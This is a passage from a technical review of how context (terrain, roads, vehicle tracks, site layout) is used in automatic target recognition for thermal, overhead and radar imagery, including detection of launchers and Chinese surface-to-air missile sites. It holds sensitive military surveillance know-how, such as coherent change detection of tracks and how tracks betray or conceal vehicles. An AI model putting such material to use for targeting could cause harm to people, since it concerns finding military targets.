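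In *Enhancing long-range Automatic Target Recognition using spatial context* (2017), Rodger, Abbott and colleagues then added context to the same network and ran it on the same detections. Rodger's doctoral thesis, *Target Classification in Multimodal Video* (2017), gives the procedure in more detail.

1. A colour camera photographs the same view as the thermal one. Software cuts the colour image into regions and labels each region as sky, vegetation, road, water or building, going by its colour, its texture and its height in the picture.
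2. The software reads the label at 20 points around the detected object: 1, 20, 40, 100 and 200 pixels above it, below it, to its left and to its right. If a point falls outside the picture, the software uses the label at the picture's edge.
3. Beforehand, the designers took about 20 photographs for each class of object, mainly from ImageNet, and labelled them in the same way. For each class they counted how often each label occurred at each of the 20 points. This gives a table of 100 numbers per class, such as the share of aeroplane photographs with sky 100 pixels to the right.
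4. For a new object, the software looks up the number that matches the label at each point and averages the 20 numbers. It does this for all five kinds of real object.
5. The software discards the network's scores for "false alarm" and "long-range target", re-weights the other five scores by the context averages, and rescales them to add up to 1. The highest score gives the class. If the network's first answer was "false alarm", the software skips the context stage.

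The designers got these probabilities by counting, but they chose the labels, the points, the photographs and the rule for combining the probabilities, and anyone can read the result.

They describe the framework as Bayesian, though the averaging isn't Bayes' rule. Suppose vegetation surrounds an object, and occurs at each point in 60 per cent of the land-vehicle photographs and 30 per cent of the drone photographs. The averages then favour a land vehicle by a factor of 2. Bayes' rule, if it treated 20 surrounding points as independent, would multiply twenty factors of 2 and give more than a million. That is far too high, because one field can cover all 20 points, so the same grass would be counted twenty times. Averaging in effect assumes that the 20 points together give about as much evidence as one. This is probably too cautious when the surroundings are varied, but that seems better than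 being overconfident.

Two other departures are harder to defend. Because each class has about the same number of photographs, the context stage treats drones, aeroplanes and lorries as equally common, whatever the district. The scale of the surroundings also differs between the photographs and the test. A point 200 pixels from a car is about one car length away if the car fills 200 pixels of an ImageNet photograph, but about twenty car lengths away if the car is a distant one, ten pixels wide, in a test image. The software therefore applies tables that describe what lies next to an object to the wider landscape.

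### Where the gain came from

With context, accuracy rose from 39.5 per cent to about 92 per cent. Rodger and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the switch from "long-range target" to "land vehicle". The thesis gives the full counts, so we can check how much of that switch needed context. The last column below, calculated from those counts, shows what the network would have scored if every "long-range target" had simply been renamed "land vehicle".

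| True class | Detections | Correct, network alone | Correct, with context | Correct, with renaming only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land vehicle | 5,146 | 0 | 4,625 | 4,701 |
| Helicopter | 773 | 749 | 762 | 749 |
| False alarm | 2,831 | 2,696 | 2,696 | 2,696 |
| All | 8,750 | 39.4% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

Renaming does slightly better than context. The starting figure was so low because nobody had marked any object in the test as a "long-range target", so every use of that label counted as wrong. The network gave it to 4,701 land vehicles, 50 false alarms and no helicopters. Changing the label to "land vehicle" is therefore correct for every real object under it, without any use of sky, road or vegetation. The context stage labelled 76 of the 4,701 as something else, 65 of them as helicopters.

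The best sign that context helped comes from the helicopters. The network alone had mistaken 19 of them for land vehicles or drones, and the context stage corrected 13 of these, presumably because they had sky around them. It did not help with the 282 land vehicles that the network had mistaken for helicopters or drones, and the number mistaken for each went up.

The 8,750 detections are also not independent. They come from video, in which the same distant vehicle appears in nearly the same place frame after frame, so they may represent only a few vehicles against a few backgrounds. That would explain why combining successive detections hardly helped. Rodger notes that the network's scores were often above 90 per cent even when it was wrong, and combining detections that share the same confident error doesn't correct it.

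The context stage may still be useful. A fair test would need distant helicopters, people and aircraft that the network had also labelled "long-range target", so that the stage had to use the surroundings to tell them apart. The rural videos contained none, and the jump from 39.5 to 92 per cent is close to what the stage would have achieved by always giving the same answer.

### The missing false alarm

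The context stage can't reject an object, because step 5 removes "false alarm" from the possible answers. It also can't recover an object that the network has rejected, because it never receives that object. The designers list both limits. In the test, 163 land vehicles and five helicopters stayed rejected, and 135 false alarms were still classed as objects. Fifty of those false alarms had carried the label "long-range target", which left their type open, but the context stage relabeled them all as land vehicles.

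That hardly mattered on this test set, because two in three detections were real objects and 99 per cent of the "land vehicle" labels were correct. In a search where one detection in 100 was a land vehicle, the same error rates would give about 90 correct "land vehicle" labels and 185 false ones in every 10,000 detections.

Rodger explains that a prior for false alarms isn't intuitive to write, since they could come from any part of an image. But they needn't come from every part equally often. Cloud edges occur in the sky, and building corners occur on buildings. The designers had 2,831 human-checked false alarms, which could have been counted to make a table like the others and then tested on different videos. Rong and Bhanu (1996) had already gone in this direction in *Modeling Clutter and Context for Target Detection in Infrared Images*. They trained a model of natural clutter on real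 examples and used contextual information about each example to improve it, aiming to reduce false alarms.

Blacknell's hedge prior changes the odds that a vehicle is present rather than bare ground. Rodger's sky and road tables are used only after the network has accepted that an object is there, and they help determine its type. A user who reads "land vehicle, 92 per cent accurate" as assurance that something is there would therefore be relying on the network alone.

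### A helicopter on a road, a tank in a field

If a helicopter lands on a country road, the network probably recognizes it at close range regardless of the surroundings. In one of Rodger's examples, the network gives a helicopter on a helipad a score of 1.0, and re-weighting cannot change the result when the other classes score zero.

At two or three kilometres the helicopter is a warm smudge, and the network would most likely classify it as a "long-range target". The software discards that score, so if it was 0.95, the answer depends on how the network divided the remaining 0.05 among the other classes, and on the surroundings. The helicopter has road to its left and right, road or grass below, and perhaps trees above. Unless many of the 20 helicopter photographs showed helicopters on the ground, the tables favour a land vehicle, and the software will very probably choose one. A lorry on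 a ridge could produce the opposite error because it has sky above it and on both sides, which may be how some of the 65 land vehicles were classified as helicopters.

Most warm objects on country roads are road vehicles, so "land vehicle" is usually the right label there, though it would be wrong for a helicopter refuelling at the roadside. The software may be most confident in this label when it has the least evidence. The label is also the same whether it comes from the network recognizing a hull or from the probability tables for roads.

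The network also could not tell a tank from a tractor, because its "land vehicle" class covers both. Adding separate classes would not help much at long range. Tanks and tractors both stand in fields and drive along roads, so with only five coarse scene labels, their tables would look much alike and the context averages would hardly change the odds. Distinguishing them would take more specific cues, such as a revetment, a column of similar vehicles or tracks through a fence.

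### Graphs of cues

Several cues are hard to combine when they depend on one another, like a worn track and the revetment it leads to. A Bayesian belief network is a standard way to represent this dependence. It is a graph in which each node is a variable with a small table of probabilities, and each arrow means that one variable affects another. If the arrow to "track" comes from "revetment" and not from "launcher", a track adds no evidence of a launcher once the software has detected the revetment. A person who disagrees can move the arrow. *Bayesian Networks for Incorporation of Contextual Information in Target Recognition Systems* (Copsey and Webb, 2002) proposed using these graphs for context.

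In this literature, "contextual" does not always refer to a target's surroundings. In *Contextual Features and Bayesian Belief Networks*, Situ, Friend and colleagues (2016) tested a belief network on radar images for combat identification, the task of telling military objects apart. They trained it at a range of viewing angles and tested it at steeper ones, where a target's radar signature changes. The network was one of several classifiers they compared with older methods, and their approach improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. But their contextual features describe the shape of the detected target, so the result is not evidence for using surroundings.

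*Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (George, 2018) does use surroundings, namely the other objects in the same image. The method learns which objects tend to occur together in each setting and uses those patterns to revise the sensor's low-confidence labels. It works like Blacknell's group of vehicles but covers many kinds of object, and it carries the same risk that a confident wrong label on one object can cause others nearby to be mislabelled.

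### Reading the prior and switching it off

An officer who doesn't know how detectors work can understand a hand-written estimate that vehicles are eight times as common beside hedges as on average, and can object that this enemy parks in barns. If a neural network learns the same association from its training pictures, nobody can read and challenge it in this way, because it is spread over the network's weights.

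Hand-written priors can be useful without being exact. Blacknell's rule uses the prior only to set a threshold on the likelihood ratio, and in the invented example the threshold on brightness moves with the logarithm of the prior. A prior that is ten times too low raises that threshold by only about 2.6 times the ground's average brightness, so a vehicle 20 times as bright as the ground is still reported both in the strip and in the open. This holds only if no prior is zero. If a designer writes "never in open fields", the detector cannot find a vehicle there, however bright it is.

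A separate context stage also makes the system easier to examine. Rodger ran the same network with and without the stage and published both sets of counts, which made it possible to compare context with plain renaming. The software in a US patent, *Method to aid object detection in images by incorporating contextual information*, calculates and displays how the context changes the confidence that an object is of interest, which guards against counting the same cue twice.

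The prior is easy to switch off in Blacknell's scheme, because giving every pixel the same prior restores the standard detector. Switching it off in the thermal system brings back "long-range target", which scored badly in the test but may be more useful to an analyst than a guess based on the grass. In both cases somebody has to notice that conditions have changed, because the software gives no warning. Anyone can read the 500 numbers in the thermal system's tables, but they couldn't learn from them that the enemy had begun refuelling helicopters on roads.

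The switch also controls only the context that the designers wrote into the tables. The crops that the thermal network classifies contain some background too. Rodger shows a walker whom the network labels correctly in a tight box and wrongly in a larger one, and an aircraft with the same problem. He attributes this to boxes that are too large or too wide for the object, and the extra background may well be part of the cause. If so, the surroundings affect the answer through both the network's score and the tables, and turning off the tables removes only the second effect.

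## Roads, water and vehicle tracks in overhead images

Designers of detectors for aerial and satellite images include the background on purpose, whereas the thermal network probably took in some background because the boxes around its objects were too loose. From above, a lorry, a roof vent or a moored boat may each appear as a pale rectangle a few pixels long, so much of the information about which one it is comes from the surrounding road or water. These detectors learn from labelled images how much weight to give the surroundings, instead of using weights set by a designer.

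### Cars and the regions around them

*Learning Spatial Context* (Heitz and Koller, 2008) describes an early model that uses "stuff" to find "things". Things, such as cars, have a definite size and shape, while stuff, such as road, grass or water, has a typical colour and texture but no particular outline.

1. An ordinary detector, which examines only a small window at a time, proposes places where a car might be and scores each one.
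2. Software cuts the image into regions of similar colour and texture.
3. The model sorts the regions into a small number of groups. Nobody tells it which regions are road. It forms the groups from the regions' appearance and from their position relative to the candidate cars.
4. For each group, the model learns how often such a region lies in a given position, for example underneath or just to the left, when the candidate is a real car and when it is a false alarm.
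5. The model uses these frequencies to raise or lower each candidate's score.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on each other, so training alternates between them until the groups and the frequencies settle.

Suppose the window alone gives a candidate a 20 per cent chance of being a car, or odds of 1:4. If a smooth grey region lies under 70 per cent of real cars and 10 per cent of false alarms, the odds for a candidate on such a region rise to 7:4, or 64 per cent. If a second group of regions, which happens to consist of flat roofs, lies under 5 per cent of cars and 45 per cent of false alarms, the odds for a candidate there drop to 1:36, or 3 per cent. That removes most roof vents, but also the cars in a rooftop car park.

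Heitz and Koller reported significant improvements over the best detectors of the time, both for cars in satellite images and for objects in PASCAL VOC, a public collection of ordinary photographs. How much context helps depends on the detector it is added to, because a weak window detector makes many easy mistakes that the surroundings can correct. Divvala, Hoiem and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that most earlier experiments with context had used home-grown datasets, often with non-standard baselines, which made the contribution of context hard to isolate. They therefore started from the strongest window detectors available on a standard dataset.

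### How far a network's view reaches

A current detector is usually a single deep network with no separate context stage. Surroundings enter through its receptive field, the part of the image that can affect a given output. A convolutional layer replaces each cell of the image with a weighted sum of that cell and its neighbors, using a square of weights called the kernel. With 3 × 3 kernels, each output depends on nine cells after one layer and 25 after two, and the field keeps growing with depth. Designers can widen it faster by using larger kernels or by spacing the weights apart, which covers more of the image with the same number of weights.

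*Large Selective Kernel Network for Remote Sensing Object Detection* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2023) presents LSKNet, a network built on the argument that different objects need different amounts of surroundings to be recognized. The lines of a soccer field identify it, but a bridge looks much like any other stretch of road unless the network also uses the water on both sides.

Each LSKNet module applies two kernels in sequence. If the first has width *k*₁, and the second has width *k*₂ with its weights *d* cells apart, the receptive field of the pair is

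*d* × (*k*₂ − 1) + *k*₁

A 5 × 5 kernel followed by a 7 × 7 kernel with a spacing of 3 covers an area 3 × 6 + 5 = 23 cells wide. In Li and colleagues' example, the pair has about 11,300 parameters, while a single 23 × 23 kernel would have 40,400. The module keeps the narrow output of the first kernel and the wide output of the second. At every position it computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each output and uses these weights to combine them, so it can use a wide view around a bridge and a narrow one around a soccer field in the same image.

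Li and colleagues tested the design on DOTA, a public collection of 2,806 overhead images with 188,282 labelled objects in 15 classes. They measured average precision, which combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct, across all score thresholds. The figures below are means over the 15 classes, out of a possible 100.

| Kernels in each module | Receptive field (cells) | Mean average precision |
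|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, then 5 × 5 at spacing 2 | 11 | 80.80 |
| 5 × 5, then 7 × 7 at spacing 3 | 23 | 80.94 |
| 5 × 5, then 7 × 7 at spacing 4 | 29 | 80.91 |
| 7 × 7, then 9 × 9 at spacing 4 | 39 | 80.84 |
| 5 × 5, then 7 × 7 at spacing 3, mixed by position | 23 | 81.31 |

Widening the field from 11 cells to 23 added 0.14 points, and widening it further lost most of that gain. Letting the network adjust its width at each position added 0.37 points over the 23-cell design. The same detector with ResNet-18, an older general-purpose network, scored 79.27. LSKNet scored 2.04 points higher than ResNet-18, and the narrowest design in the table was already 1.53 points higher.

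The experiment compares ways of using a wide view and includes no detector with a narrow one, so these numbers do not show that context adds only a fraction of a point. The small version of LSKNet stacks 13 modules in four stages. If the stages work on maps 4, 8, 16 and 32 times coarser than the image, as is usual, even the narrowest design, at 11 cells, can in principle draw on a region about 1,800 pixels wide, and the test crops were 1,024 pixels wide.

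### Which classes gained

The closest evidence on individual classes comes from replacing the whole backbone network. The table compares the scores that Li and colleagues published for the detector Oriented R-CNN when it uses its usual backbone and when it uses each of three versions of LSKNet.

| Class | Usual network | LSKNet, lowest to highest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | 74.11 | 76.52 to 80.86 | +2.4 to +6.8 |
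| Small vehicle | 79.71 | 81.37 to 82.20 | +1.7 to +2.5 |
| Bridge | 61.09 | 61.47 to 63.13 | +0.4 to +2.0 |
| Large vehicle | 85.35 | 85.87 to 86.10 | +0.5 to +0.8 |
| Ship | 88.82 | 88.64 to 88.66 | −0.2 |
| Roundabout | 70.80 | 69.58 to 71.35 | −1.2 to +0.6 |
| Harbour | 82.42 | 78.66 to 79.19 | −3.8 to −3.2 |

Small vehicles gained in all three versions, which fits the argument that small objects need their surroundings most. Harbours lost in all three. Bridges, Li and colleagues' clearest case for context, gained between almost nothing and two points, depending on the version. LSKNet differs from the usual network in more than its receptive field, so even the consistent changes can't all be attributed to context.

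The paper opens with a picture in which only the surroundings distinguish a ship from a vehicle, yet the network did not improve on ships. *LSKNet*, an extended version by Li, Li and colleagues (2024), reports gains of 2.49 points on small vehicles and 3.59 on ships. The first figure matches the scores in that paper, but 3.59 is the gain for swimming pools, and the score for ships fell from 88.82 to 88.66. The older network probably already covered enough of the surrounding water. The extended paper also reports larger gains on a second collection, FAIR1M, including 6.53 points for roundabouts and 6.11 for bridges, so the benefit for a class depends on the images as well as on the class.

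Li and colleagues also measured how much surrounding area the trained network used. For each class, they divided the area of the receptive field that the network selected by the area of the objects. As they expected, bridges had the highest ratio and soccer fields the lowest. But a soccer field is hundreds of times larger than a car, so its ratio would be small whatever the network did. The bridge result is more persuasive, because bridges are not especially small.

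Later designs adjust the same trade-off between context and noise. *Poly Kernel Inception Network for Remote Sensing Detection* (2024) introduces *PKINet*, based on the observation that small kernels miss distant context for large objects, while large kernels add noise for small ones. *PKINet-v2* (2026) adds long, thin kernels, which suit slender objects such as bridges.

Attention is another way for a network to use an object's surroundings. The network compares each candidate object with the others and adds a weighted mix of their features to that object's features, so a row of clear lorries can help it identify a blurred rectangle in the same row. *Context-Aware Aerial Object Detection* (2024) adds such a stage to a standard detector. It argues that relationships between objects, and between objects and their surroundings, are stable in aerial images because everything lies on roughly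 one plane with little overlap or distortion. This is true of the geometry, since two lorries ten metres apart look the same distance apart anywhere in the image. But whether lorries park in rows depends on habit, which an overhead view does not make more stable.

*Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 265 publications from across object detection. It divides context into the designer's knowledge before seeing the image (prior), the area around the object (local) and the whole scene (global). It recommends combining local and global context, because the scene alone would mislead when a dog may be in a park or a bedroom. It also lists "objects out of context" among the difficulties that detectors face, then proposes context as a remedy for the whole list. This is good advice for a blurred or half-hidden object, but for an object in the wrong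 place, more context makes the problem worse unless the detector gives the object's own appearance enough weight to overrule the context.

### Objects in the wrong place

DOTA's test images come from the same collection as its training images, so a detector could score well on them while relying heavily on roads and water. Changing the surroundings while keeping the object the same would test this reliance directly.

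Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, made 131,885 altered images from 4,952 everyday photographs in COCO, a standard detection benchmark, and ran five detectors of different designs on them. In some images they moved, turned, shrank or enlarged one object within its own scene and filled the hole it left. In others they replaced the background with a plain colour, a gradient, blurred noise or, in a further test, a photograph of another place.

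The last test was the most damaging. For photographs with a single object, the number of missed objects rose by 90 per cent for the least affected detector and by 227 per cent for the most affected. A detector that had missed 10 objects in 100 would miss 19 after the first increase and 33 after the second. False alarms fell by between 33 and 61 per cent, probably in part because the researchers chose replacement backgrounds in which software had found no objects, leaving little to mistake for one.

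Average precision stayed at 78 to 93 per cent of its original level while misses doubled or tripled, so it greatly understated the damage. The detectors seem to have formed fewer usable candidates, since Zlotnikov and colleagues found that most of the lost objects had not merely slipped below the reporting threshold of 0.25. If so, an operator who lowered the threshold would recover few of the launchers missed in unexpected places.

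Plain backgrounds did less harm. A solid colour raised misses by an average of 13 per cent, and blurred noise by 32 per cent. The comparison is loose because the plain-background test covered all the photographs, while the other covered only those with one object from 30 chosen classes. Still, the difference is consistent with a detector treating surroundings as evidence. A blank background should then have little effect on the odds of detecting an object, while a background typical of other objects should lower them.

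Pasting an object into a photograph leaves traces, so a detector might fail because of an unnatural edge rather than an unfamiliar setting. Zlotnikov and colleagues therefore ranked 36,335 objects in the unaltered photographs by how strongly each object's class is associated with its type of scene, and found the same pattern of suppression. Detection was best at moderate compatibility and got worse towards both extremes, so unfamiliarity isn't the whole explanation. They suggest that a highly typical scene creates specific expectations that an object can fail to meet.

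Every detector trained with altered images did better than the detector trained only on the original photographs, on both ordinary and altered test images. This was a better result than the methods for removing unstable cues achieved, perhaps because detectors trained with altered images can still use the background and are only given more examples of objects without their usual background.

All these photographs were taken near the ground, so the results carry over to overhead detectors only in part. Rotating an object within its scene raised misses by an average of 94 per cent, but cars in satellite images can face any direction, and detectors for such images are trained on objects in many orientations. Shrinking an object raised misses by 106 per cent, an increase that mostly reflects lost detail. Replacing the background comes closest to the case of a lorry in a ploughed field or a boat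 on a trailer. To run the same test on overhead images, researchers would cut out vehicles photographed on roads, place them in fields and woodland clearings at the same scale and sun angle, and count the misses separately for each setting.

A detector moved to another region may also have trouble because the surroundings look different. A network that learned roads as dark, straight strips may not recognize a pale gravel track, and it would then score a lorry on that track as if it were in a field. The error comes from how the network recognizes roads, not from a change in drivers' habits. Training on more images of gravel tracks would fix it, but would not help in a region where drivers really do leave the road.

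Models that connect pictures with language can make the opposite mistake and name an object that the scene suggests but doesn't contain. One plausible cause is that they are trained on captions that describe whole scenes, so a model can learn to associate the word "ships" with quays and cranes as well as with hulls. *Context-Aware Aerial Object Detection* uses one such model, CLIP, to give its detector information about the background. A score that indicates a harbour is harmless as a description of the background, but software that treats it as evidence of a ship needs to have learned how often harbours are empty. The test with empty revetments would also work here, with pictures of empty harbours.

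### What two radar passes reveal

Vehicle tracks are also part of the surroundings, but unlike the road a vehicle chooses, they are made by the vehicle itself. Radar can also date tracks through coherent change detection, which compares the phases of two SAR images. Each pixel in a SAR image stores the strength of the echo and its phase, which is the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo returned.

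1. An aircraft or satellite images the same ground twice from nearly the same path, perhaps a day apart.
2. Software aligns the images so that each pixel covers the same patch of ground in both.
3. For each small window of pixels, the software computes the coherence, a number between 0 and 1:

coherence = |Σ *a b\**| / √(Σ|*a*|² × Σ|*b*|²)

Here *a* and *b* are the values of one pixel in the two images, each combining strength and phase, and the star reverses the sign of the phase. If nothing has moved, the phase differences are the same across the window, the products reinforce each other and the coherence is close to 1. If something has disturbed the soil, the phase differences are random, the products largely cancel and the coherence drops towards 0.

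Coherent change detection is sensitive because the radar's wavelength is short. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a stone that moves 7.5 millimetres towards the radar shifts its echo by half a cycle, since the wave's round trip shortens by twice that distance. A tyre that presses down loose gravel can therefore leave a dark line in the coherence image even if the ordinary radar images from before and after look identical.

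The size of the window used to estimate coherence is a compromise. A tyre mark one pixel wide fills a fifth of a 5 × 5 pixel window, so the coherence there falls only to about 0.8. A 3 × 3 window gives a darker line but a noisier estimate. *Vehicle track detection in CCD imagery via conditional random field* (2016) names other sources of low coherence as the main difficulty for automatic detection. Wind moves leaves, rain disturbs soil, and the surface of water keeps changing. Smooth tarmac returns so little signal that noise dominates its phase, and tyres hardly mark it. Tracks therefore show up mainly off the road, where a detector that has learned to expect vehicles on roads is most likely to miss the vehicle.

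Much of the published work on finding vehicle tracks comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. *A Model-Based Approach to Finding Tracks in SAR CCD Images* (2015) lists surveillance and search and rescue among the uses. The main problem for software is separating track-shaped lines from everything else that is dark in the image. *Vehicle track segmentation using higher order random fields* uses two regularities, that tracks curve gently and run in parallel pairs, to join tracks that noise has broken. *Convolutional networks for vehicle track segmentation* trains a network to learn such regularities from examples, using kernels with spaced weights like those in LSKNet.

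*Scalable Track Detection in SAR CCD Images* reports the strongest figure, an F-score of 0.988 on a standard dataset, up from 0.907, using a small network built from 3 × 3 kernels. The F-score combines the share of true track pixels that the software finds with the share of its track labels that are correct, so it depends on how common tracks are in the test images. If tracks cover 1 per cent of those images and both shares are 98.8 per cent, the software wrongly labels about one in 8,000 of the other pixels as track. On ground where tracks cover one pixel in 10,000, the same error rates would make more than half of the track labels wrong. An analyst could quickly dismiss many of the wrong labels if they were isolated specks, but less easily if they followed a ditch or a fence.

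A fresh track leading to a bright spot is good evidence that the spot is a vehicle. Suppose that one in 50 bright spots in open country is a vehicle, and that fresh tracks lead to 40 per cent of the vehicles and 0.4 per cent of the boulders and sheds. The likelihood ratio is then 100, and a fresh track raises the chance that a spot is a vehicle from 2 per cent to 67 per cent.

A track is weak evidence of a vehicle's type, because a tractor and a launcher crossing the same field both leave one. The spacing of its two lines gives some information, since a tank's tracks run nearly 3 metres apart and a lorry's wheels about 2, but bulldozers and farm machines overlap with both. Tight turns, convoys of identical tracks or a route that avoids every farm gate can also be clues to the type. A track does not show whether anyone may lawfully attack the vehicle. Sandia National Laboratories' *Vehicle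 track detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* describes software that accordingly passes the detected tracks to a radar analyst.

Deception works differently in radar coherence images than in photographs. A crew that brushes out its tracks disturbs the soil again, so the brushing shows up as a broader strip of low coherence. False tracks are easy to make with any lorry, and rain between the two radar passes can hide real tracks by lowering coherence across the whole scene.

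### When a miss costs more

Road context saves analysts time. If strips along the roads cover 2 per cent of a search area of 1,000 square kilometres, and a detector raises one false alarm per square kilometre everywhere, 980 of the 1,000 false alarms come from outside the strips, where vehicles are rare. Raising the detection threshold there removes most of the analysts' checking work while missing few vehicles. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what the missed vehicles are.

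It pays to report a candidate when

odds that it is a target > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

In the invented district, before habits changed, a vehicle with a launcher's shape standing in the open had an 8 per cent chance of being a launcher, or odds of about 1:12. Reporting it is worthwhile if missing a launcher is more than 12 times as bad as a false alarm. If a report only sends an analyst to look for a minute, finding a launcher has to be worth about 12 minutes of the analyst's time. Checking all 420 such vehicles would take seven hours, and 32 of them would be launchers. If a report leads to a weapon being released, the same odds are far too low.

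The odds given to vehicles in unusual places are too low for two reasons. First, those vehicles tend to be the ones that matter. Jamali and colleagues illustrate prior knowledge with a lion on a city street, which is very improbable but is also the one animal there that everybody would want reported. Likewise, an army is most likely to move launchers off their pads when it expects to fire them or to be attacked. Second, the learned habits date from quieter times, as they did in the invented district once the launchers dispersed.

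A detector can also keep its users from noticing that more launchers are off-road. If it reports only vehicles near roads and pads, analysts confirm launchers only there, and the next training set repeats the pattern. Checking a random sample of off-road candidates every week, whatever their scores, would show whether the share of launchers among them is rising. This takes a fixed amount of time and doesn't require guessing the enemy's intentions.

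Sampling can't help with vehicles for which the detector formed no candidate, which is the failure that Zlotnikov and colleagues found. Fresh tracks can help find some of these vehicles, because software can follow a new pair of lines to where they stop and send that patch of ground to an analyst. The search depends on whether the ground takes a mark, so it works on loose soil and fails on rock, on tarmac and under trees.

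## Surface-to-air missile sites in southeastern China

A surface-to-air missile site is easier to find from orbit than the vehicles that fire from it, because its pads and roads don't move and can cover five hectares. Researchers at the University of Missouri trained networks to find these sites along the Chinese coast opposite Taiwan. The networks learned mainly from the ground layout, which a vehicle detector would treat as background.

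### A ring of launch pads

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual layout as four to six launch pads in a ring or half-ring around a command position. Each pad is a flat patch of bare earth or concrete, usually circular. Earth revetments surround many of the pads, and an outer road often links them so that crews can move launchers quickly. The radar that guides the missiles may stand on a raised ramp in the middle of the ring or just outside it.

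A ring of launchers lets the battery fire in any direction, and a ramp lifts the radar above nearby trees and buildings. Each feature alone is weak evidence of a missile site, since a concrete circle might be a helipad and many housing estates have a loop road, but six circles evenly spaced around a ramp are rare outside missile sites.

Marcum and colleagues cropped their training images to 256 metres on a side, at 1 metre per pixel. A launch vehicle 12 metres long and 3 metres wide covers 36 of the 65,536 pixels in such an image, so the network has to classify each image almost entirely from the surrounding ground.

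The labels were also based on features on the ground. The team started with an open-source list of sites around the world and checked each one against a satellite image. A single image often could not show whether a site was active, inactive or long abandoned, because crews move launchers between sites, take them on exercises and store them in nearby buildings. The checkers therefore accepted a place if it had several launch areas and related features in a recognizable pattern. They accepted 2,570 places, then dropped 361 whose pads did not fit in the image, leaving 2,209, of which 108 were in China.

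In this dataset, a place is labeled a missile site because it has the layout of one. The layout practically defines the class, so it can't be a shortcut within the data, but it can become one in use if an army builds sites that look different.

### Negative examples from five kilometres away

The network also needed pictures of places without missile sites, and the choice of those pictures determines which cues are useful in training. Armies tend to put air defences near coasts, cities and air bases. If the negative examples had come from random points on the globe, most would have shown forest, desert or open farmland, and a network could have scored well by recognizing the outskirts of a coastal city.

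Marcum and colleagues took four negative examples for each missile site, 5 kilometres to its north, south, east and west. The terrain there is usually much the same as at the site. The season, sun angle and camera probably are too, because one satellite image is normally wide enough to cover both places. When these match, a classifier can't use them to tell sites from negative examples.

The matching doesn't extend to the ground of the site itself. Builders level and clear a site, while the land 5 kilometres away is mostly fields, woods and houses, so a network could do well by looking for bare, level earth. Quarries and building plots would reveal this shortcut, but few of them lie exactly 5 kilometres from a missile site. As a remedy, Marcum and colleagues suggest that later work feed the candidates that people accept or reject back into training.

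When Marcum and colleagues showed the networks black-and-white versions of the test pictures, average accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point for the three deeper networks, so the colour of the soil mattered little. They infer that the networks go by shapes and how they are arranged. That is plausible, but bare earth looks bright and smooth in a grey picture, so the networks may still be using it. A more direct test would keep a site's pads and soil but scatter the pads out of their ring.

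For the search, the team trained the network only on the 94 Chinese sites outside the search area. Software turned images of these sites into 893,376 pictures by mirroring, rotating, shifting and greying them. The copies train the network to recognise sites that face any direction or sit off-centre, but they still contain only 94 layouts.

The best Chinese-trained network averaged 98.2 per cent accuracy, against 96.4 per cent for its counterpart trained on sites worldwide. Marcum and colleagues call this strong evidence for training by country, but it is weaker than that because they tested each network on its own kind of site, never both on the same images, and Chinese sites vary less. They attribute the higher accuracy to Chinese sites looking alike, which is also a reason to expect the network to do worse if China changes its designs.

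### Searching the coast

The search area covered about 94,000 square kilometres of land. The list included 14 sites in this area, and students who searched the images by eye found two more. The network examined about 88,600 square kilometres because some places had only coarse imagery and were left out.

The detector scored 19.7 million overlapping images and gave 9,278 of them a confidence of at least 99 per cent. Software then merged neighbouring detections into 2,079 candidate locations. If each candidate counts as one square 256 metres wide, people had to check only 0.15 per cent of the land, a 660-fold reduction according to Marcum and colleagues. Reviewers also saw the surrounding tile, 1,280 metres wide. Checking every tile in full would have meant covering about 3,400 square kilometres, a 26-fold reduction.

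| Searchers | Method | Average time | Average F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three students with about 700 hours of image work | By eye | 60 hours | 90.0% |
| Four novices | Checking candidates | 42 minutes | 89.9% |
| Two people with at least 1,000 hours of image work | Checking candidates | 43 minutes | 96.8% |

After an adjustment for the land that the network skipped, the novices were 81 times as fast as the students. That figure compares different people and counts only human time, leaving out the roughly 13 hours that four graphics processors took to process the images.

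The novices spent a little over a second on each candidate and were very good at rejecting false ones. Between them they wrongly accepted three, all in the same one-degree square of the map and so quite possibly the same lookalike. They were worse at recognizing real sites, and one novice found only 11 of the 16.

Reviewers could have found at most 15 sites, because the software discarded a real one before anyone saw it. The network had scored that site at 99.999 per cent, but no neighbouring picture of it crossed the threshold, and the software removed lone detections as noise to reduce false alarms.

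Marcum and colleagues are extremely confident that the area holds 16 sites because several people, searching in two different ways, agreed on that number. But the searchers' briefing drew partly on the same list that supplied the training data, and it came with about 15 pictures of Chinese sites. If the coast has a site with an unfamiliar layout, all the searchers might have missed it for the same reason and still agreed on 16.

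One of the two new sites has its pads in a half-ring facing Taiwan, a layout seen at none of the more than 100 other Chinese sites in the collection. All three students found the site, and the network flagged it too. So what the network learned carried over to a moderate change of layout in at least one case.

### Sixteen true sites and 338 false ones

Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) searched the same coast again in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, using a better network trained on 101 sites elsewhere in China. In tests on images held back from training, the network correctly classified 99 per cent of sites and 99.75 per cent of other places. On the coast it found all 16 sites but also wrongly flagged 338 other places.

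The cause is the low base rate of sites. The searched land divides into about 1.35 million squares 256 metres wide, and 16 of them contain a site, or one in 85,000. A detector that mistook one ordinary square in a hundred for a site would report about 13,500 false sites, and one report in 850 would be right. The real detector made only one false report per 4,000 squares, but 21 of its reports were still wrong for each one that was right. For half the reports to be right, it would have to make only one mistake in 85,000 squares.

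Searching for smaller objects produces more errors because the software has to examine more and smaller pictures. Cannaday and colleagues estimate that a detector with 99 per cent accuracy, working on pictures 64 metres wide that overlap by half, makes 88,000 errors in 10,000 square kilometres. Over the whole search area, it would make about 780,000. They warn that so many errors tire analysts and turn them against the software.

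Their answer is to look for small objects only where the site detector has already found something:

1. The site detector scans the whole area and proposes 354 candidates.
2. Software cuts out a tile 640 metres wide around each candidate, at half a metre per pixel.
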